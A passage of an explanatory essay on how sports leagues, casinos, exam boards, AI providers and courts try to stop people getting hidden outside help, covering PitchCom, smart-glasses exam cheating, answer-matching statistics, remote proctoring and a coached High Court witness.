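In 2022 the league approved PitchCom, a device that lets catchers call pitches without finger signs. According to *MLB informs clubs PitchCom is approved for '22 season* (2022), the catcher chooses the pitch and its location by pressing buttons on a nine-button sleeve. The pitcher hears the choice through a receiver in his cap, and up to three fielders can also wear receivers. Hypebeast's *MLB Approves Wearable Pitch Calling Devices for Regular Season* adds that the device encrypts the messages. AP's *Sign of times* describes the change as the end of a tradition more than 150 years old.

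The 2019 rules all limited the use of video that still showed the catcher's signs. To protect those signs, the league had to find every camera, delay every screen and trust every monitor, and a single gap could expose them. With PitchCom, a club can watch the catcher live from any angle and see no signs to decode. The device also leaves a runner on second base no signs to read, and it lets the pitcher and catcher work faster.

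The league made PitchCom optional, so a catcher who still signals with his fingers is as exposed as before. PitchCom sends signs by radio, so encryption is essential to keep them secret. Even then, a pitcher may give away a pitch by how he holds the ball or moves his arm, which no device for sending signs can prevent.

### New rules for 2026

In 2026 the league began letting players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, which created a new source of useful live data. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. According to *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, within about two seconds and without help. A one-bit signal from the dugout, "challenge" or "don't", would be enough to cheat.

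The league delays the information in some places and removes it in others. Sam Neumann of the sports media site Awful Announcing, citing The Athletic, reports that broadcasts showing the strike zone run about nine seconds late and that pitch locations appear in the league's app about five seconds late. Both delays are longer than the time a player has to challenge. The fast video feed inside the ballpark doesn't show the strike zone or pitch locations. Clubs may not use their own ball-tracking systems during games. Umpires can refuse a challenge if they think a player had help, and the league reviews video of every challenge.

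In July 2026 the league also barred clubs from using dugout iPads to get advice from AI. It had long supplied the iPads for video and data, and a custom tab let clubs open other programs. Some clubs used the tab to get recommendations on substitutions and pitches during games. *MLB Reportedly Outlaws Use of Dugout iPads to Access AI* (Sam, 2026) relays an estimate that up to a third of teams had used the tablets for at least one of these purposes, and that some fed live game information into generative models.

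A review by the league's competition committee found that the clubs had complied with the regulations, according to ESPN's *MLB restricts using dugout iPads for AI-assisted in-game strategy* (2026). Adam Ottavino, a former New York Mets pitcher, said he had heard that the Mets paid several hundred thousand dollars for a program that helped choose pitches; the club did not comment. The league told clubs about the change on 11 June and switched off the tab on 15 July. The league controlled the tablets, so it could do this for every team at once without searching anyone.

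### The allegations against Mike Postle

Poker players bet on hidden "hole cards", and a broadcast is far more interesting if viewers can see them. At Stones Gambling Hall, a casino near Sacramento, California, the table read radio chips inside the cards, and the production system added the cards to the video. The public stream was delayed, so a player watching it would see only hands that were already over, but production staff could see the hole cards while the players were still betting.

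Mike Postle won regularly in these games in 2018 and 2019. In September 2019 Veronica Brill, who had played in them and commentated on the stream, said publicly she suspected him of cheating. Other players then studied the archived videos. They estimated that he had won about $250,000 and had finished ahead in the great majority of his sessions, a record they thought no honest professional could achieve. They also collected hands in which he made an unusual decision that turned out to be right. Postle denied cheating.

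Nobody has proved that Postle cheated, or that anyone at Stones passed him information. The casino said it had investigated an earlier complaint and found no evidence of cheating. After the public allegations, it suspended the broadcasts and hired an outside lawyer to investigate, but the investigation produced no public finding against him.

More than 80 players sued Postle, the casino and its tournament director. In June 2020 a federal judge dismissed the claims against Postle, mainly because California public policy bars people from recovering gambling losses in court, so the ruling did not decide whether he had cheated. Most of the players settled with the casino and the director that September, and their lawyer said he had found no forensic evidence of cheating at Stones. Postle sued Brill and others for $330 million for defamation, but dropped the case in 2021.

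The statistical argument is weaker in cash-game poker than in chess, because poker has no equivalent of the chess rating, which gives a good idea of how well an honest player should do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a player finishes ahead in 36 of 40 sessions. If an honest player of his ability finishes ahead 60% of the time, the chance of a record at least that good is about one in 35,000. If the rate is instead 80%, because his opponents are weak and he tends to leave while he is winning, the chance is about one in 13.

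Postle's unusual hands could be stronger evidence than his winnings, because they concern what he appeared to know. But his accusers picked those hands after becoming suspicious, as Brogeland did with his first bridge deals. A fair test would also count the hands in which Postle guessed wrong.

### People who have the live feed

A broadcast delay binds only the public, so a longer one would do nothing about production staff who can see the cards at once.

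J.T. Watkins, who ran the replay room for the Boston Red Sox in 2018, needed live video for his job. The league found that he sometimes also used it during games to update what he had told players about opponents' signs. In MLB's *Commissioner decision on Red Sox investigation*, the commissioner suspended him for the 2020 season, barred him from running the replay room in 2021 and took a draft pick from the club.

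A replay official needs live video, so the league assigned someone to sit beside him and monitor him. A poker producer can usually work with delayed video. The system can keep the hole cards sealed until the hand is over, then show them to the production staff and commentators. This keeps anyone in the production room from seeing the cards during the hand, much as PitchCom kept anyone from seeing the catcher's signs by replacing them.

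A few technicians may still need access to the live card data when the equipment fails. The casino should give access to as few people as possible, and someone outside the production team should keep a log of who opened the data and when. Investigators could then check whether a suspected player did better when a particular person had access, and could clear staff who had never opened the data. The log would not record someone looking over a colleague's shoulder, so the screen has to be in a room that other people can't enter during play.

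## Hidden helpers in exam halls and in exams taken at home

Exams aren't broadcast live, so a candidate who wants outside help has to get the questions out of the room himself. Smart glasses have made this much easier. They have a camera in the frame and a link to a language model, usually through a phone, and some can show the answer inside the lens, where only the wearer sees it. In 2025, engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested a pair on an undergraduate exam. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), the answers scored 92.5%, enough to place in the top five of more than 100 students.

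### What gave the glasses away

South Korea reported its first cases in May 2026. Proctors at technical certification exams in three cities checked some candidates' glasses because their shape looked odd, according to Financial News' *The Shape of Those Glasses Looks Strange* (2026). The agency in charge invalidated three results, went to the police and discarded questions that might have leaked.

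The same month, two people wore smart glasses to the TOEIC, an English test that many employers use in hiring. Financial News reported that proctors found both pairs before the exam began, so no questions leaked. But an official from the committee that runs the test told Herald Corp that proctors flagged the two near the start and waited until the end to check them, to avoid disturbing others. If the official is right, the two may have worn the glasses throughout the test. The committee cancelled their scores and banned them for four years.

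Liu (2026) reports in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* that proctors at a medical school's entrance exam in Taiwan noticed a candidate staring oddly at the paper, inspected the candidate's glasses and found that the frame was giving off heat. In Guangzhou, China, invigilators saw a green light in a lens, according to Dunya News' *AI smart glasses cheating attempt foiled during university exam in China* (2026). At the University of Auckland in New Zealand, an invigilator spotted a pair of smart glasses, which an announcement before the test had banned. The reporter Luka Forman writes that the university took the glasses away, let the student finish and later imposed a penalty.

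Two more Korean cases followed at university entrance exams in October. The University of Seoul removed a candidate on 3 October and banned them for three years. A week later, supervisors at Yonsei University checked everyone before the exam, but one student reportedly switched to smart glasses afterwards and wore them for part of the test before anyone noticed (Jung Da-hyun, 2026, *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure*).

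In every report that explains how the glasses were discovered, a person noticed something. Most of the clues were weaknesses of current hardware. Firstpost's *How Chinese students are using smart glasses to cheat in exams* lists overheating and a weight of up to 50 grams, about twice that of ordinary glasses. Manufacturers are working to fix both. Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that most of the known cases were "just happenstance". The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many candidates wear such glasses undetected.

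### A cheat whom no supervisor noticed

Tax accountants in South Korea qualify through a two-stage national exam. In April 2026 one candidate got 159 of the 160 first-stage questions right, and after the written stage in July he had the best overall result. He mentioned his scores in a media interview, and people in online forums found them suspicious. On 13 November the government said it would seek an investigation.

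Two days later he confessed on a lawyer's YouTube channel. IANS's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026) quotes him as saying that he photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent the pictures to a generative model and checked the answers on a smartphone. He said he had also done this in an exam for public accountants, and he gave the police a written statement. By his own account, he took a camera and a phone into at least three sittings, and no supervisor caught him.

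His top score started the inquiry, but it could not have proved much by itself, because someone gets the top score in every exam. The confession was much stronger evidence.

Multiple-choice papers suit this kind of help because the answers are short. If each question has five options, the answers to all 160 amount to about 370 bits, as much data as a 46-character text message. A written paper requires far more copying. The candidate scored 663 out of 800 in the written stage, a much lower share than in the first stage, though written papers are also harder to do well on. It still made him the top scorer.

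The day after the national college entrance exam in November, President Lee Jae Myung called for a swift overhaul of the testing system, and a state commission has suggested replacing multiple-choice exams with written answers and essays. Educators told Jung Da-hyun (2026), in *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny*, that essays would not prevent cheating with AI and could be hard to grade fairly. The October cases support the first point, since the University of Seoul's exam was an essay exam.

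### The figures from England

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, published *Cheating in exams with high-tech smart devices poses growing threat* in June 2026. In it, chief regulator Ian Bauckham warns that "smart spectacles" might come next, after phones and watches, and says that the regulator has to "move really fast".

The statistics behind the warning are about older devices. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports 2,225 proven cases involving phones and other communication devices in the summer of 2025, up from 2,140 a year earlier. The 2025 cases made up 44.3% of all student malpractice. There were 1.38 million students taking exams, so roughly one device case was proven for every 620 students.

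Most of these students probably did not have a hidden helper, since bringing a device into the exam room is an offence in itself, as it is in chess. The penalties suggest that exam boards saw big differences between cases. About 20% of cases ended in a warning and 55% in a loss of marks. Ofqual's *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026) reports 545 disqualifications, about a quarter of cases.

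The figures also leave out undetected devices, and the published categories don't separate smart glasses from phones, so they don't show whether cheating with smart glasses is rare or common. Whichever is true, invigilators can enforce a ban more easily if candidates don't arrive with a phone, which is why Bauckham welcomed the government's decision to keep phones off school premises altogether.

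### Inspecting every pair of glasses

Rules against smart glasses spread quickly in 2026. China required officials to screen all glasses at its June national entrance exam, which more than ten million people take. The College Board banned smart glasses from the SAT, the American admissions test, from March. In Korea, the medical college at Chung-Ang University had already told supervisors in September 2025 to look for thick frames and for candidates who kept touching them. But *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026) reported that several other leading Korean universities had no specific rules in summer 2026. By then Samsung had shown a slim pair without a display, which a supervisor looking for thick frames could easily miss.

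Korea's biggest test of these rules came on 19 November 2026, with the College Scholastic Ability Test, or CSAT. Supervisors checked glasses in every session. If a pair looked suspicious before a session, the student had to put it on the desk for a trained inspector to check. The ministry planned to have one inspector at each of the 1,312 test sites. A student found with smart glasses would lose that year's results, and one who wore them during the exam would also be banned from the next year's test. If a supervisor became suspicious during a session, the check had to wait until the end, which avoided interrupting honest students but also let a cheating student finish the paper.

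*AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung Min-ho, 2026) reports a union poll in which 82.3% of teachers said wearers would be hard to identify under the procedures. Metal detectors are little help, because ordinary glasses contain metal too. The ministry decided against radio-frequency detectors for 2026 because, the education minister said, differences between test sites could cause errors. Such a detector may pick up a phone in the corridor or the house next door, and it doesn't show who in the room is carrying a device.

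Even a careful inspection disturbs many honest people. About 554,000 people registered for the exam in 2025. Suppose a similar number took it, half of them wore glasses, and supervisors wrongly suspected one ordinary pair in 200. Supervisors would then stop about 1,400 honest students, or roughly one at each site. If another 100 students wore smart glasses and supervisors stopped all of them too, more than nine in ten of the students stopped would be innocent.

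An inspector can usually clear an innocent student within minutes, which is a great advantage over a suspicious statistic, but the timing of the inspection can still do harm. A teacher told Jung Min-ho that a momentary loss of composure can affect the result. One candidate, Shin Ha-seong, told Park (2026), in *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears*, that he worried about his ordinary horn-rimmed glasses and had heard of others switching to metal frames.

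A university can make everyone leave their phone outside, but a student whose only prescription lenses are in smart frames needs them to read the exam paper. Auckland deals with this by taping over the camera. The tape stops the glasses from photographing the questions but doesn't block a display or speaker, so it works only if the questions can't get out another way.

### Pencils, stickers and phone alarms

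The tax exam confession came four days before the CSAT, and the government added rules almost daily. Students could bring only graphite pencils, and the test sites supplied pens, erasers and correction tape. Officials advised against clothes with buttons, which can hide a camera, and at one school a proctor covered a student's button with a sticker. Yi (2026), in *Universities tighten rules to curb AI cheating on weekend essay exams*, reports that some universities also covered clothing that could hide a camera and restricted personal writing tools at their essay exams that weekend.

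These measures are cheap, and they address a weakness of the glasses checks, since the cheat in the tax exam did not rely on glasses. But someone could hide a camera in many everyday objects, and each new rule covers only a few of them. The late changes also confused at least one student, who told Park that rules kept changing and that he no longer knew what to pack.

The most unusual control was the government's plan to send two disaster alerts to mobile phones, one before the exam and another at an unannounced time. According to Yonhap's *Additional disaster alert planned during CSAT to catch AI-assisted cheaters* (2026), the alerts would sound at full volume for 10.5 seconds, even on a muted phone. A phone that can reach an online helper will usually receive the alert too, and the sound shows who is carrying the phone, which a reading on a radio detector does not.

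The alarm sounds in the middle of an exam that decides where people go to university. Jung Min-ho (2026) reports in *CSAT anti-cheating measures draw more ridicule than reassurance* that the president told officials to consider giving extra time if the alerts caused serious disruption. A student who forgot to hand in a phone would also set off the alarm. The government also proposed a reward of at least 100 million won, about $75,000, for reports of cheating. That might bring forward a witness or an accomplice, but it would also pay people to accuse a rival who had done well honestly.

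In the end, the education minister said that he could not guarantee that officials would detect all cheating with AI.

### Cutting the connection

If supervisors can't find every device, they can try to stop the devices from communicating. Korea's three mobile carriers agreed to suspend public Wi-Fi within 100 metres of every CSAT test site for 24 hours at the government's request. They mostly did this remotely, by stopping the networks from broadcasting their names (Jhoo, 2026, *Wi-Fi blocked near test sites, only pencils allowed as gov't guards CSAT*).

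Shutting off free Wi-Fi for a day probably did little to prevent cheating, and it also cut off neighbours. Nobody could block private routers or phones that share their own connection, and the government did not shut down the mobile network, which the alerts needed. Cheats with a mobile data plan could therefore still get online.

A jammer would do more, because it transmits noise on the frequencies phones use and keeps them from picking up the network. But the noise spreads beyond the school and can prevent people nearby from calling an ambulance. Many countries, including the United States, forbid private jamming for this reason. One teacher told Jung Min-ho that blocking signals would be the most direct solution, but admitted that it might also cut off the network schools need to run the exam. Jamming is easier to justify in a single sealed building, such as the Sistine Chapel during a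 papal conclave, than in 1,312 schools in the middle of towns.

Some governments switch off the internet for everyone. Iraq has done this for years, and in 2025 it again cut access across most of the country for about two hours on exam mornings. The cuts usually start at around 6 a.m. because they are mainly meant to stop leaked papers from spreading before the exam. They do little to stop a candidate from consulting a helper once the connection is back.

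Nearly all the disruption from an internet shutdown during exams falls on people who aren't taking them. A two-hour shutdown on each of ten exam mornings leaves every household, shop and hospital without service for 20 hours, although only a small part of the population is taking an exam and few of those would cheat. In 2024 the Indian state of Assam suspended internet access during a recruitment exam for government jobs. The Gauhati High Court then ruled that the state would need the court's permission to do so for another exam.

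Neither jamming nor a shutdown affects a language model that runs on the device itself. Such models are weaker than the best online ones, but they can answer many exam questions and they improve every year. Cutting the connection will therefore probably protect exams less and less, while disrupting everybody else as much as before.

### Giving candidates different papers

After the smart glasses case, Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at Auckland, told Forman that his department now mostly uses pen-and-paper tests with randomised multiple-choice questions, so that neighbours have different papers. This takes organisers some work, but it requires no searches and barely bothers honest candidates.

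Giving candidates the same questions in different orders is a good way to stop many people from using one set of answers. Suppose an accomplice sends out the key to version A of a paper with five options per question. A candidate who follows it on version B will get only about a fifth of the answers right. His answers may also reveal the cheating, because it is hard to think of an innocent explanation if they score 20% on his own paper but would have scored 95% on version A.

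Giving later candidates different questions also makes leaked questions less useful. *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* (Jha, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the University of Sydney began investigating allegations that people had recorded exam content with miniature cameras and distributed it online. Organisers who use different sets of questions have to make sure the sets are equally hard, or adjust the marks.

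Giving candidates different versions of an exam does nothing to stop cheating with smart glasses connected to a language model, because the model can answer the questions on each candidate's own paper. Randomising questions was designed for a time when one helper's answers had to serve several people, but AI can give every candidate a personal helper.

### When AI companies switch off the helper

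A control can also work on the helper itself. More than 13 million students sat China's national entrance exam, the gaokao, over several days in June 2025, all at known times. Bloomberg reported that several Chinese AI companies restricted their chatbots during exam hours so that they would not answer photographed questions. This is a provider-side control, because the company that runs the helper applies it rather than the exam supervisors.

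Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi turned off photo recognition completely during exam hours, and users who tried it saw a notice that this was to keep the exam fair. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but refused to answer if the photographs showed exam questions.

Blocking photographs makes sense because a camera is the easiest way to get a question out of the hall. Typing in a page of geometry or a long reading passage takes time, and a supervisor is more likely to notice. Blocking photographs also avoids many of the problems of searches. Nobody has to decide whether a pair of glasses looks suspicious, and honest candidates don't notice the block because they aren't using a chatbot during the exam.

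The restrictions do affect everyone else who uses the chatbots. One annoyed user complained on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about having to download ChatGPT again to ask about pictures. The biggest gap in the restrictions is that they cover only companies that take part, so a candidate with access to a foreign service such as ChatGPT could still use it. So could anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, which the developer has published for others to run themselves. Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish such models and can't switch off other people's copies, just as the developers of the chess engine Stockfish can't. The restrictions didn't affect human accomplices either.

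Nobody can tell from the exam results how much cheating this prevented. Chinese exam halls also use searches, cameras and signal blocking, which may have stopped many would-be cheats before they could upload a photograph. The control probably works best against people who act on impulse with the app they already have, because someone who has bought a hidden camera and planned for months can find another AI model.

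This approach suits the gaokao unusually well because the exam takes place once a year, at fixed times, in one country whose government has great influence over the companies. But an exam is in progress somewhere in the world nearly all the time, and a company with customers everywhere can't turn off photo recognition for each one. It would need a narrower filter. For example, exam boards could send companies the text of a paper just after the exam starts, so that chatbots refuse only those questions. Ordinary users would hardly notice, but exam boards would have to trust many companies with the paper, and the filter would have to recognise questions from poor photographs and paraphrases.

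A company could also help after an exam by checking its records for pictures of the paper that users uploaded during the exam. This might identify a cheat who had escaped every search. But the company would also be looking through the private conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong, so investigators should need a legal order and a specific reason to request such a check.

### Why shared mistakes are so revealing

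If candidates share answers, their answers may show it. Matching right answers are weak evidence, because candidates who know the subject will agree anyway. There are usually several ways to get a question wrong, so matching wrong answers are much stronger evidence of sharing.

Suppose investigators suspect that one candidate copied from another. An answer he copied is certain to match, while the chance that an answer he chose alone matches is the share of honest candidates of his ability who choose the same option. The likelihood ratio for a match is therefore one divided by that share. The table shows how quickly the evidence grows if each question counts independently.

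| Answer that both candidates chose | Share of honest candidates who choose it | Likelihood ratio for one match | For ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to an easy question | 95% | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| Right answer to a harder question | 80% | 1.25 | 9 |
| Popular wrong answer | 20% | 5 | 10 million |
| Unusual wrong answer | 5% | 20 | 10 trillion |

The last column shows only the matches. A fair test must also count the questions the two candidates answered differently, just as the bridge investigators had to count the cards that didn't fit the code.

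For a fuller example, take two candidates who both got the same 20 questions wrong. Each question has three wrong options, and the two chose the same one 18 times. If the wrong options are equally popular, two honest candidates agree on a given question one time in three. The chance of at least 18 matches is then

*(190 × 2² + 20 × 2 + 1) / 3²⁰ = 801 / 3,486,784,401*,

or about one in 4.4 million. The three terms in the numerator count the ways to get 18, 19 and 20 matches.

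But many people choose some of the same wrong answers. If honest candidates agree half the time, the chance rises to 211/2²⁰, or about one in 5,000. Classmates who learned the same mistake from the same teacher may agree even more often. Investigators therefore need to know how popular each wrong answer was among similar candidates.

They also need to know how many pairs they are comparing. A thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs. If every pair were honest and had a one in 5,000 chance of matching this closely, about 100 pairs would match. Thirty candidates form only 435 pairs, so the chance of even one such match is below one in ten. The same match is therefore much stronger evidence when a tip, a seating plan or some other lead has already narrowed the group.

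In May 2025, police arrested a man at a test site in Tokyo on suspicion of sitting the TOEIC English test under another person's name. He was wearing smart glasses and had a small microphone inside his face mask, and police suspected that he was passing answers to other candidates. The case widened, and that July the institute that runs the test in Japan cancelled the results of 803 people who took it between May 2023 and June 2025, and banned them from the test for five years.

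According to Japanese news reports, the institute had looked for people whose registered address matched or resembled the arrested man's. A shared address is weak evidence by itself, because honest students may live in the same dormitory or apply through the same language school. But it narrows a huge number of candidates to a group small enough to examine closely. The case therefore supports combining records with other evidence, but does not show that comparing answers alone can find cheats.

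Comparing answers also can't show who copied from whom. A good student whose neighbour copied from her has the same matching answers as he does. Investigators have to find other evidence, such as the seating plan, before they punish both.

Language models make the method less useful. Two strangers may make the same mistakes because they asked the same model. An exam board can check for this by giving its paper to the leading models afterwards, but better models make fewer mistakes to compare. The Korean tax candidate got only one of 160 answers wrong, so investigators could have found at most one shared mistake.

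They would have to rely on right answers to very hard questions instead. A right answer to a question that only one in ten candidates gets right is weaker evidence than an equally rare mistake, because the very best honest candidates might get it right nine times in ten. For them, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The exam board would need independent evidence of the candidate's ability, as a chess federation has in a player's rating, but most people take a professional exam too few times to provide it.

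### Exams taken at home

Organisers at least control the room in an exam hall, but a candidate at home controls the room, the network and usually the computer, and the organisers see only what the webcam shows. Remote proctoring software is supposed to make up for this, typically by recording the candidate's face, voice and screen and flagging behaviour such as looking away for a long time for a person to review.

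Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested one of these programs, Proctorio, in a controlled experiment. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), by Laura Bergmans and colleagues, describes how 30 computer science students took a test at home. The researchers asked six to cheat in various ways and five to behave nervously but take the test honestly. The other 19 simply took the test.

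The software flagged none of the six cheats, and a person who independently checked the recordings caught one. Bergmans and colleagues concluded that the software's sensitivity, meaning the share of cheats it flags, was close to zero, and compared the software to a placebo. Most of the students believed that proctoring would deter cheating, so it may deter some as long as people think it works.

Six cheats are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the software caught 39% of cheats on average, it would still miss all six about one time in 20. The students also knew far more about computers than most candidates do, and Proctorio may have changed since 2021. But language models have made cheating easier since then, because a cheat no longer needs a friend who knows the subject.

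A later study by Jason Chan and Dahwi Ahn, *Unproctored Online Exams Provide Meaningful Assessment of Student Learning* (2023), gives a more favourable picture of home exams, though not of the software. It compared the scores of about 2,000 students in 18 courses at a US university that closed suddenly in spring 2020. The students had taken exams in person in the first half of the term and took them online without supervision in the second. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.59, so students who did well in person also tended to do well at home. If cheating had been widespread and some students had gained much more from it than others, the correlation should have been weaker. But cheating that raised everybody's score by the same amount wouldn't affect the correlation, and the students took these exams more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

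#### Who gets flagged by mistake

Automated proctoring software may miss cheats and still flag honest people. It can only compare a candidate's behaviour with what it treats as normal, and some people move, speak or look at a screen differently because of a disability. In *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students* (2020), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, gives examples such as students with tics, blind students whose eyes move in unusual ways, and students who often need the toilet because of a bowel disease.

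Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 honest candidates have a disability that causes unusual movement, and that the software flags 30% of them and 4% of the other 950. It would flag 15 disabled candidates and 38 others, so the disabled candidates would be 5% of the total but receive 28% of the flags. These rates are invented, but these candidates will be flagged disproportionately whenever the software treats unusual movement as suspicious.

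A careful human reviewer will dismiss most false flags, but the candidate may still have to wait for a result, explain a medical condition to a stranger or spend the exam trying to sit still. Telling the organisers about the condition beforehand can help the reviewer, but the candidate then has to give up some privacy to get a fair hearing. Errors also have sources other than disability. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues found in *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (2022) that one program was more likely to flag students with darker skin for review.

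Some organisers also make candidates film their room before the exam. This can reveal notes on a wall or another person at the desk, but only if they are there during the filming. In August 2022 a US federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had carried out an unreasonable search by making a student show his bedroom in this way.

#### The return to exam centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) is a London-based professional body with more than half a million students worldwide. It introduced remote exams during the pandemic, when candidates could not travel to exam centres. In December 2025 it announced that it would end them from March 2026, except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that the "sophistication" of cheating systems was outpacing the safeguards ACCA could put in place. The organisers of the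 LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, announced a similar change from August 2026.

Candidates can get hidden help in exam centres too, as happened in the Korean tax exam months later. But ACCA can search people there, choose the computers and have someone walk round the room. A candidate in a centre has to hide a device from a person a few metres away, while at home he only has to keep it out of view of a camera he set up himself.

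The change is a burden for candidates who live far from a centre or who took exams at home because of illness or caring duties. An exception for special circumstances helps some of them. However, candidates who qualify because of a disability may be among the few who still take the exam under remote proctoring, where the software is more likely to flag them by mistake. An organiser could avoid this by sending a human invigilator to the candidate's home, which should be affordable for a small number of exceptions.

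## Keeping witnesses and papal electors free of outside advice

Witnesses and cardinals are not scored on their performance, but other people rely on their testimony and votes being their own. A judge wants to hear what the witness remembers, and the Catholic Church wants each cardinal to vote for the man he thinks should be pope.

### A coached witness at the High Court

In January 2026 the High Court in London heard a dispute over who owned Oneta, a small property company. One of the claimants, Laimonas Jakstys, said he had never signed the agreement that handed the company to a builder. He was a party as well as a witness, so he stood to gain from the outcome. Few documents survived from the time, and much depended on whom the judge believed. Judge Agnello's judgment, *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), describes what happened when the other side's barrister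 began to question him.

Jakstys answered through an interpreter and paused noticeably before each reply. After several questions the barrister, Sarah Walker, said she could hear interference coming from around him, and the interpreter sitting next to him could hear it too. Walker knew that smart glasses existed and asked if he could take his glasses off. They were smart glasses, and the judge had him remove them. A few questions later, while the interpreter was translating, a voice began speaking aloud from the phone in Jakstys's jacket. The judge had him hand the phone and glasses to his solicitor.

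Jakstys denied that he had been getting answers through the glasses. He let the court photograph his call log, which showed several calls that day to a contact saved as "abra kadabra". The last was at 13:27, three minutes before he started giving evidence. He said the contact was a taxi driver and he had been telling him that he didn't know when he would finish. He blamed the voice on ChatGPT. On 22 January his barrister told the court that Jakstys said he had been robbed of both his phones and his passport the day before, but Jakstys produced no police report.

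The judge found that the last call had stayed open while he testified, and that someone was using the glasses to coach him. She concluded that the voice became audible because the phone had lost its connection to the glasses. She did not decide who the helper was. Walker argued it was a Lithuanian lawyer, the only person following the trial by video link, but nobody has established this.

The court had allowed the link on condition that the claimants named the observers, gave their locations and confirmed that they could lawfully watch. The judge therefore knew who was watching, but these conditions couldn't stop an observer from telephoning the witness. The judge had the link switched off the next morning. That may not have been enough, because someone on an open phone call to the room can also hear the questions.

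The judge rejected all of Jakstys's evidence, both the few answers he gave with the glasses on and what he said on later days without any device. She did so also because his written statements were full of arguments that other people had clearly prepared, and because he had not searched his emails for relevant documents, which the rules required. Having rejected his account, she accepted the evidence of three people who said he had signed the agreement in front of them, even though a document examiner appointed by both sides saw "very strong evidence" that the agreement was not genuine in its present form. The claimants lost on the question of who owned the company.

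### Whether a questioner can tell by listening

Jakstys was caught because of his equipment. His pauses alone would have been much weaker evidence, because he kept pausing after the glasses were gone. The judge thought he was stalling. She also thought that two other witnesses on his side understood English well and used the interpreter to gain time to think, though nobody suggested that either of them had a helper.

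Suppose a coached witness pauses before 80% of his answers, and an evasive witness without a helper pauses before 60%. Each pause then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favor of coaching. Ten pauses in a row would have a combined ratio of about 18 if they were independent, but they aren't, because a witness who is slow to answer one question will usually be slow to answer the next.

In the years before his death in 1984, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether people notice when someone is speaking another person's words. He called the speakers "cyranoids", after Cyrano de Bergerac, who gives a friend the words to woo a woman. A cyranoid wears a hidden earpiece and repeats a helper's words almost as soon as he hears them. In one pilot study, teachers interviewed children of 11 and 12 who were repeating Milgram's answers, and the teachers noticed nothing unusual.

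Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie of the London School of Economics repeated and extended this work in *Revisiting Milgram's Cyranoid Method* (2015). In the first experiment, people talked face to face with an adult who was repeating another adult's words. In the second, a child spoke an adult's words, and an adult spoke a child's. Their conversation partners generally assumed they were speaking for themselves, even when the speaker and the person supplying the words were decades apart in age.

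In *A Truly Human Interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie replaced the human helper with a chatbot and had a person speak its replies. The result depended on what people were looking for. In one experiment, they knew they might be dealing with a chatbot and had to identify it. The human speaker made the chatbot seem more human but did not help it pass as one. In another experiment, nobody had mentioned chatbots, and the great majority of those who met the human speaker sensed nothing robotic. People who read the same kind of replies on a screen were much more likely to sense something robotic.

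The chatbots of 2015 often gave nonsensical answers that a suspicious questioner could notice. Questioners have largely lost that advantage. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a model at the same time, then say which was which. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

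Delay is becoming a weaker clue too. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that GPT-4o replied to speech in 0.32 seconds on average. The psychologist William Marslen-Wilson showed in 1973 that some people can repeat speech with a lag of about a quarter of a second. A witness relaying the model's answer could therefore start speaking as little as about 0.6 seconds after the question, which is shorter than many honest pauses. If the witness uses an interpreter, a helper who understands the original question has even more time, because they can work on the answer during the translation.

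None of these experiments resembles a cross-examination. The conversations were short and friendly, nothing depended on them, and the questioner had no documents to check the answers against. A barrister can ask about things the witness should remember and a helper is unlikely to know. Walker, for instance, asked Jakstys about a 13-minute call. Jakstys replied with a speech about how the builder had rung to congratulate him on his baby, but the call log showed that Jakstys had made the call. Such questions expose a prepared story, whether the witness is hearing it through an earpiece or has memorised it. They can also catch an honest person who has forgotten a detail, so they are better at showing that an account is unreliable than that someone is feeding the witness answers.

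### Help before the hearing

Taking away devices doesn't remove advice a witness has already memorized. In the High Court case, the judge believed others had given Jakstys the replies he needed, including a story about how the builder might have obtained his signature when a baby's cot was delivered. The courier story in his written statement differed from the one he told in court.

English courts let witnesses in criminal cases learn how a trial works but forbid anyone to rehearse their evidence with them. The Court of Appeal set out this distinction in *R v Momodou* (2005). A language model makes it easy to rehearse in private, because the witness doesn't need to find a lawyer willing to break the rule. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a trial stopped in July after it emerged that the complainant had prepared with AI-generated documents. Court of Appeal judges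 raised concerns about regulation.

Expert witnesses differ because the court wants their professional opinion and they routinely use tools to form it. In November a judge told experts to be open about their use of AI, in line with a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). This disclosure lets the other side ask what the model contributed and whether the expert checked it. Disclosure would be of limited use for someone describing what he saw, because once he has rehearsed with a model, neither he nor the court may be able to separate his memory from its suggestions.

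### Smart glasses at the courthouse door

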